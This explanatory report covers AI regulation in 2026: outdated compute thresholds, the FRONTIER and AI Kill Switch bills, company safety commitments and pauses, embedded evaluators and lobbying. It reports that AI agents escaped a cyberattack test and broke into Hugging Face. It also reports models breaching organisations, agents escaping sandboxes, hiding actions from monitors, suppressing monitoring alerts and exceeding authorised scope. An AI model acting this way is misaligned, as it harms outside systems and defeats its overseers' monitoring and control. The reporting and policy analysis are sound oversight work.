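A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when a legislature passed a law would take a sixteenth as many 32 months later, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. The largest new models would still exceed 10²⁶, but a smaller developer could build a model as dangerous as those that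 had worried the legislature, and the law would not apply to it.

A threshold set in dollars can become outdated even faster than one set in computing power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would apply to systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, the same training run could fall below that threshold even if training methods did not improve.

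Rules about processes avoid much of the problem of laws becoming outdated as AI advances. A company can write a safety plan, report an incident within 72 hours or let in an auditor regardless of whether its model handles three-minute tasks or 16-hour ones. The technical detail goes into the plan, which the company can revise in weeks. But a process rule still needs some threshold to determine which companies must follow it. It can also become outdated if it is based on a wrong assumption about when harm occurs. A duty to test models before release, for example, is based on the assumption that the danger starts at release.

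A rule that avoids technical detail can also be applied inconsistently. Under the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, private verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That standard will never go out of date, but two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

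Legislatures can delegate the details to an agency, which can revise them without a new law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold this way, unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Kill Switch bill would have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but its sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. If training keeps getting more efficient, an official would need to lower the computing threshold.

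American agencies may find such deadlines hard to meet. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the 16 federal rules it examined took about four years on average. Courts have also become more willing to overturn agencies' readings of the law. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and an AI law that depends on regular updates would be safer from legal challenge if it granted that discretion explicitly.

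A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to return to a subject they might otherwise leave alone, but they may renew the law without much thought. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers that the Patriot Act of 2001 had set to expire.

Expiry dates can also be too distant for AI. The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but METR's measure grew 270-fold in the same length of time. The summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such limit, and the bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress in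 a statement carried by Capitol Releases to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, companies might temporarily be subject to neither state nor federal rules.

### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents built on two of the models, one unreleased, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its training. Nobody died in the incident, and governments had a clear warning and time to act on it.

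| Who acted | What they did | When | Legal effect by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the US House | Introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | None, because neither had passed |
| European Commission | Gained power to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers | 2 August | Binding rules, but no fine |
| Governor of California | Signed two laws on private auditing | 9 September | No duty on developers to hire an auditor |
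| President Trump and six companies | Signed an accord on internal controls and auditors | 29 September | None, because the accord is voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an inquiry, then sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 30 September and mid-October | The companies must supply information, but no new rules |
| Eight state attorneys general | Sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws | Mid-October | A lawsuit against one company |

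The quickest actions in this table were not really responses to the breach. The two House bills appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft published on 4 June. The EU had decided in 2024 when its new powers would begin. Axios reported that even the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

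The breach did give the bills' sponsors a new argument. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it on the day she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, saying such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her statement appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), released by Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

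The FTC's inquiry concerns consumer protection, over which the agency has long had authority. The agency is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that by 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found a violation. An inquiry like this can uncover facts that a legislature needs and lead to penalties for a company that misled its customers, but it cannot require every developer to contain its tests. The states' lawsuit has the same limit, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes it only as a claim that OpenAI violated consumer protection laws.

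The EU took the longest to make its law, but only the EU had enforceable duties broad enough that they might apply to the breach. Soares reported that a European trade body for small technology companies still complained of Europe's "silence" in the days after the breach. The Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is unclear how much of the episode the law covers because of the dispute over tests before release.

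### Whether the bills would have covered the breach

The Kill Switch bill has a similar gap. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

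Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. The department could argue that the breach still counts because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still going on.

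The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model has no customers and earns nothing. OpenAI might have been covered because one of the two models involved was already public. If both had been unreleased, the bill would probably not have applied, even though an unreleased model may be more capable than anything the company sells.

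The FRONTIER Act would come closer. It lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, and its summary, unlike California's law, includes no requirement that someone be hurt. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The commerce secretary could order a halt to a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

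This power would apply to an unreleased model before anyone was harmed, which the Kill Switch bill's emergency power would not clearly do. But the FRONTIER Act would also limit federal officials by making these orders their only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Commerce used export controls in June for a different reason, but to prevent such a catastrophe it would have to meet the new law's tests instead.

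### Why Congress had not acted by December

Part of the delay comes from how the House divides work among its committees. The 269-page June draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and workforce programmes as well as frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped that committee would hold a hearing in November.

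Some members wanted to go faster. On 16 September, ten representatives from both parties wrote to House leaders urging them to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Another 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

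Johnson had said three days earlier that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House left until after the midterm elections. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A better committee system would not have been enough, because the people who controlled the House's timetable and the president, whose signature a bill needed, did not share the sponsors' sense of urgency.

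After the Democrats' victory in November, the bill's authors began to diverge. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would set a federal minimum. States could keep more protective laws, whereas the original bill would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build its next models. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text.

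Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the Kill Switch bill, wanted the House to pass it before the Congress ended on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress dies, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills and drafts were circulating, but members of Congress had not agreed on which core ideas should become law. They also had not decided whether federal rules should preempt state ones, or whether the Senate should create a committee on AI. To protect their own committees' authority, some incoming House chairs had lobbied against a special AI panel. Twenty weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Congress had not passed a law in response.

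One proposed solution is to slow AI development. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. This would address the pacing problem directly, but a compulsory pause would also need legal authority, which may be harder to get from Congress than the rules themselves.

### The drug law of 1938

Disasters have sometimes made Congress act within months. In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No federal law required toxicity tests, and the company had checked only the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

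The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only because the label was wrong. Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which meant that it contained alcohol, but it contained none. As Carol Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the agency assigned its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the case and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made.

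President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The act required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Eight months understates how long Congress took, because senators had been arguing over a new drug law since 1933. Drug makers had fought it, and legislators had disagreed over whether the FDA or the FTC should control advertising, much as House committees now compete over AI. The disaster led Congress to require proof of safety in a bill that was otherwise largely ready, and Congress settled the advertising dispute in a separate law in March 1938.

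Other conditions helped. The cause was certain, and the remedy was cheap: testing the mixture on a few animals would have revealed the danger. The FDA already had people across the country who could enforce a new rule. The victims were identifiable, and a mother's letter to Roosevelt about her dead daughter became widely known.

The sponsors of AI legislation in 2026 had bills ready, as their predecessors did in 1937, but lacked most of the other advantages. The breach harmed a company rather than children. No cheap test shows whether a model is safe, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, cannot compel developers to do anything. If a worse incident creates a majority for regulation, Congress will probably pass whatever text has already been drafted. It therefore matters to draft bills even when they have no immediate chance of passing, and to fix gaps such as the exclusion for structured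 testing before such an incident occurs.

### Whether the warnings will come in time

A government that acts only after disasters can still do well if it survives and learns from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this method fails for a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, made a more ordinary version of this complaint at the conference where Obernolte spoke, saying that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm.

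One reply is that smaller accidents usually come first, and laws passed in response can help prevent larger ones. In 1938, after a medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 requirement to hold the application back, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The 1938 law thus helped to prevent thousands of injuries.

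AI has already caused smaller accidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face and later cases in which OpenAI's agents interacted with US government websites without permission. These accidents are useful warnings about agents that escape control. They are much less useful as warnings about someone using a model to make a biological weapon, which might happen without smaller, visible incidents first. Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks just because no warning shot has occurred.

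The reply also depends on people noticing the smaller accidents, which may become harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that the reasons for their actions are getting harder to understand. Incident reporting is therefore worth requiring early, while companies can still detect most of what goes wrong.

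Finally, governments have to act on a warning before the danger grows beyond what they were warned about. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would have doubled about once between Hugging Face's announcement and 4 December. The senators who argued over the drug bill for five years had more time, because poisonous solvents were no more dangerous in 1938 than in 1933.

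## Whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments

Leung wanted private laboratories to lead while governments caught up. The laboratories have since made enough public safety promises for outsiders to check how well they keep them. They have kept many of the promises that were easy to keep and rewritten some of the harder ones. In 2026 they also stopped work several times when no statute required it.

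### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have both staff and outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
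- encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards
- mark sound and images that AI has generated
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

A company that ignored these promises faced no penalty, and the White House set up no system for monitoring them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies as follows:

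1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise about weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which employees have access.
2. For each company, they collected what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports.
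3. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.
4. A company's score was the share of the 30 indicators for which its publications contained enough evidence.

The companies' average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI met 25 indicators, or 83 per cent, and Apple met four, or 13 per cent. Protecting model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Encouraging outsiders to report flaws averaged 34 per cent. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but companies that make no such models received those points automatically. The seven companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

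These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never describes in public scores zero. It may have a good reason for silence, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero hardly develop their own models, and another, Meta, was then publishing the weights of its main models for anyone to download. The 17 per cent means that the public could not check most companies' security, which may have been better than it looked.

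A company could also earn a point for one constructive step while doing something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

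The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but it would have done that anyway to sell them. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe development, and they may already have been doing more of this work. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such promises should report six months later on what they have done and what they changed because of the promise.

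OpenAI's lead is less certain than the rest of the results. The paper's summary names it as the top scorer, but the list of results also gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83 per cent. Those scores would give the six Forum members an average of 77 per cent, not the stated 74, so at least one listed score is probably too high.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has experts grade developers on a wider range of evidence, including companies' answers to a questionnaire. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival. The grades depend heavily on what the graders think a company ought to do, but the index, like the White House study, found that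 a few leading developers disclose and do much more than the rest.

### Promises that companies rewrote

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

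Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

The argument against a company stopping alone is reasonable, but accepting it removes the pledge when it was most needed. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and the most likely reason it would is that a rival is close behind.

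The new reports did give outsiders more to check. When METR reviewed part of the February report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also showed METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. In a report on its summit promises for the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards its models need, and called it "a living document". Two months later, it revised the framework to let itself relax the requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google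 has said in its Frontier Safety Framework since February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

All three leading American developers have thus made some of their restraint conditional on what rivals do. A law that applied to all three would remove much of this problem, at least among the companies it covers.

Companies have also failed to keep promises without formally changing them. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. It dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024. Fortune reported that year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received the promised computing power. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul when it released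 Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full account of its safety tests. Google had published more detail some weeks after the release, and said it was honouring its commitments.

California's SB 53 makes it harder for large AI developers to quietly abandon their safety commitments. They must follow the safety framework they publish, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They can still weaken the framework, and they can put less into this legally required document than into their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to the Californian and European laws, applies to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

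### The pauses of 2026

Four decisions in 2026 are the best evidence that developers will sometimes restrain themselves. Two of the decisions interrupted reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
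| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use by its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

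Each decision followed misbehaviour by the company's own models. An agent that escapes from a test can damage its developer's systems and reputation as well as other people's systems, so the developer has a selfish reason to stop it. Business customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a profitable model endangered only outsiders.

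Fear of legal action may also have contributed. By September the EU could fine OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry. What they had seen may also have alarmed some of OpenAI's leaders. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered, and they probably reinforced one another.

OpenAI's September pause in training is the best documented. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors.

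The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

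OpenAI decided when to pause training, what to fix, and when the repairs were good enough. A regulator with power over the pause could have required proof that the repairs worked before training resumed, if its staff could judge that proof. Still, OpenAI paused within days of the September incident, faster than any legislature has responded to the breach at Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the companies

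On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had long done outside evaluations. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain work from a move to embedded evaluators, but its argument is sound, since one of the models involved had not been released.

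Anthropic began first. Six METR employees now have desks and computers at the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms for METR at Anthropic are noticeably better than those for Apollo at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
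|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records needed for agreed questions |
| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
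| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR's terms seem to have improved through bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

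Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their conclusions, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and not all of them have METR's rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. There is good reason for caution with such information, but a biological attack would mostly harm outsiders, so this is a bad area for the evaluator to have the weakest rights.

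OpenAI's programme drew more criticism because Altman had promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

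Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which lets readers know the report is incomplete. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

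The other three groups have narrower or more commercial tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure it is supposed to satisfy. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

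Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented it as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention the promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the programme, but OpenAI had already made at least one of its agreements with evaluators. Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, three days before the suit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as admitting that political pressure forced its hand, but it quotes only a statement that the programme supports the company's commitments under the accord. Outside pressure and the hope of avoiding something worse are still likely motives. Reuters reports that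 companies are promoting evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down.

Apollo's four months will run into 2027, and Transluce's six weeks had not passed by early December, so it was too early to know whether OpenAI would accept the publication of a finding that embarrassed it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is one page long. Each company agrees to have four layers of control:

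1. Technical controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and has any faults fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

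The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for outside checks, but the government has no part in them. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves. The accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal duties.

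A company could claim to have kept the accord whether it hired METR and gave it wide access or hired a firm that reads its paperwork and asks few questions. Some auditors have complained about this. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an audit firm asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap they describe is real, though both writers work in the industry that would benefit from more demanding audits.

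The accord also applies the same commitments to companies with very different businesses, a mistake Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so monitoring a model during training means something different for it than for OpenAI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. It will study risks as well as opportunities, but nothing announced so far makes it responsible for checking whether the six companies keep the accord.

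### Promises as evidence in court

A company may still be liable for a voluntary promise if a court finds that the promise misled people. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its safety assurances were deceptive and that its testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance (AP, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

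California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but counting violations differently could make it much larger. The other demands matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, and he wants a court order requiring secure testing environments and better monitoring.

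If Bonta wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them. They may also disclose less, because some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, including its October admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A law that requires such reports avoids this problem because a company cannot protect itself by staying silent.

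### Boards, trusts and shareholders

People inside a company can act faster than a court if they have the power and want to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had full legal authority over the company but could not use it against the wishes of the staff, many of whom stood to profit from a planned share sale.

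OpenAI's charitable parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some of its authority over the business when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors must consider the charitable mission and not shareholders' profits.

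These protections exist partly because the state had leverage, since OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta says his office investigated for a year and a half and obtained concessions, including a commitment to prioritize safety.

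The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of the Foundation's role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of committed critics that had opposed the restructuring, argued that the agreements were meant to cover decisions such as how soon to resume training. It saw early signs that the Foundation was not exercising enough oversight. OpenAI's public account of the pauses gives outsiders little evidence that the Foundation, rather than the company's managers, decided anything, though a committee can do useful work in private.

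Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The Trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that an independent trust does not guarantee that a company will keep a particular promise. The episode does not show that the trustees are weak, because they may have agreed with the decision.

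A company can also give up its special legal status. Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024. The change became widely known only in 2025.

Stock market listings would bring in more people who can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to account. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of such a company for neglecting its public purpose. If the company is unlisted, they must together own at least 2 per cent of its shares, which would be $20 billion worth in a company valued at $1 trillion. If it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A listed company must also tell investors about serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

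Shareholders would still mostly care about harm that lowers the value of their shares, and they may lack the votes to change anything. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already listed, but outside investors cannot outvote their founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together control a narrow majority at Alphabet.

### Employees

Staff know more than any trustee or shareholder about whether a company follows its policies. OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, though AIWI had advised OpenAI on the earlier version and so was partly judging its own suggestions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists retaliation and intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct that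 employees can report. It may be less useful if OpenAI breaks a promise like the one Altman made in a social media post, which the company could argue was never its policy.

Later in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They then said publicly that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, Boise State Public Radio reported. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI was punishing criticism. But evaluators rely on people in Korbak's position to tell them what to look for, and other employees may now be more careful about what they say.

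## How industry money and rivalry between countries affect regulation

A government with the will, staff and legal powers to regulate AI could still fail if companies shaped the rules to suit themselves, or if it held back for fear that another country would overtake it. Lobbyists often combine the two pressures by telling officials that strict rules would let China take the lead.

### How companies influence officials

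*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it results from industry influence and harms the public interest. This definition excludes lobbying for good rules, as well as bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts about American policy on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts were academics or worked for think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of these models. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

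| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that cannot afford their own computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
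| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the only people who understand AI |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

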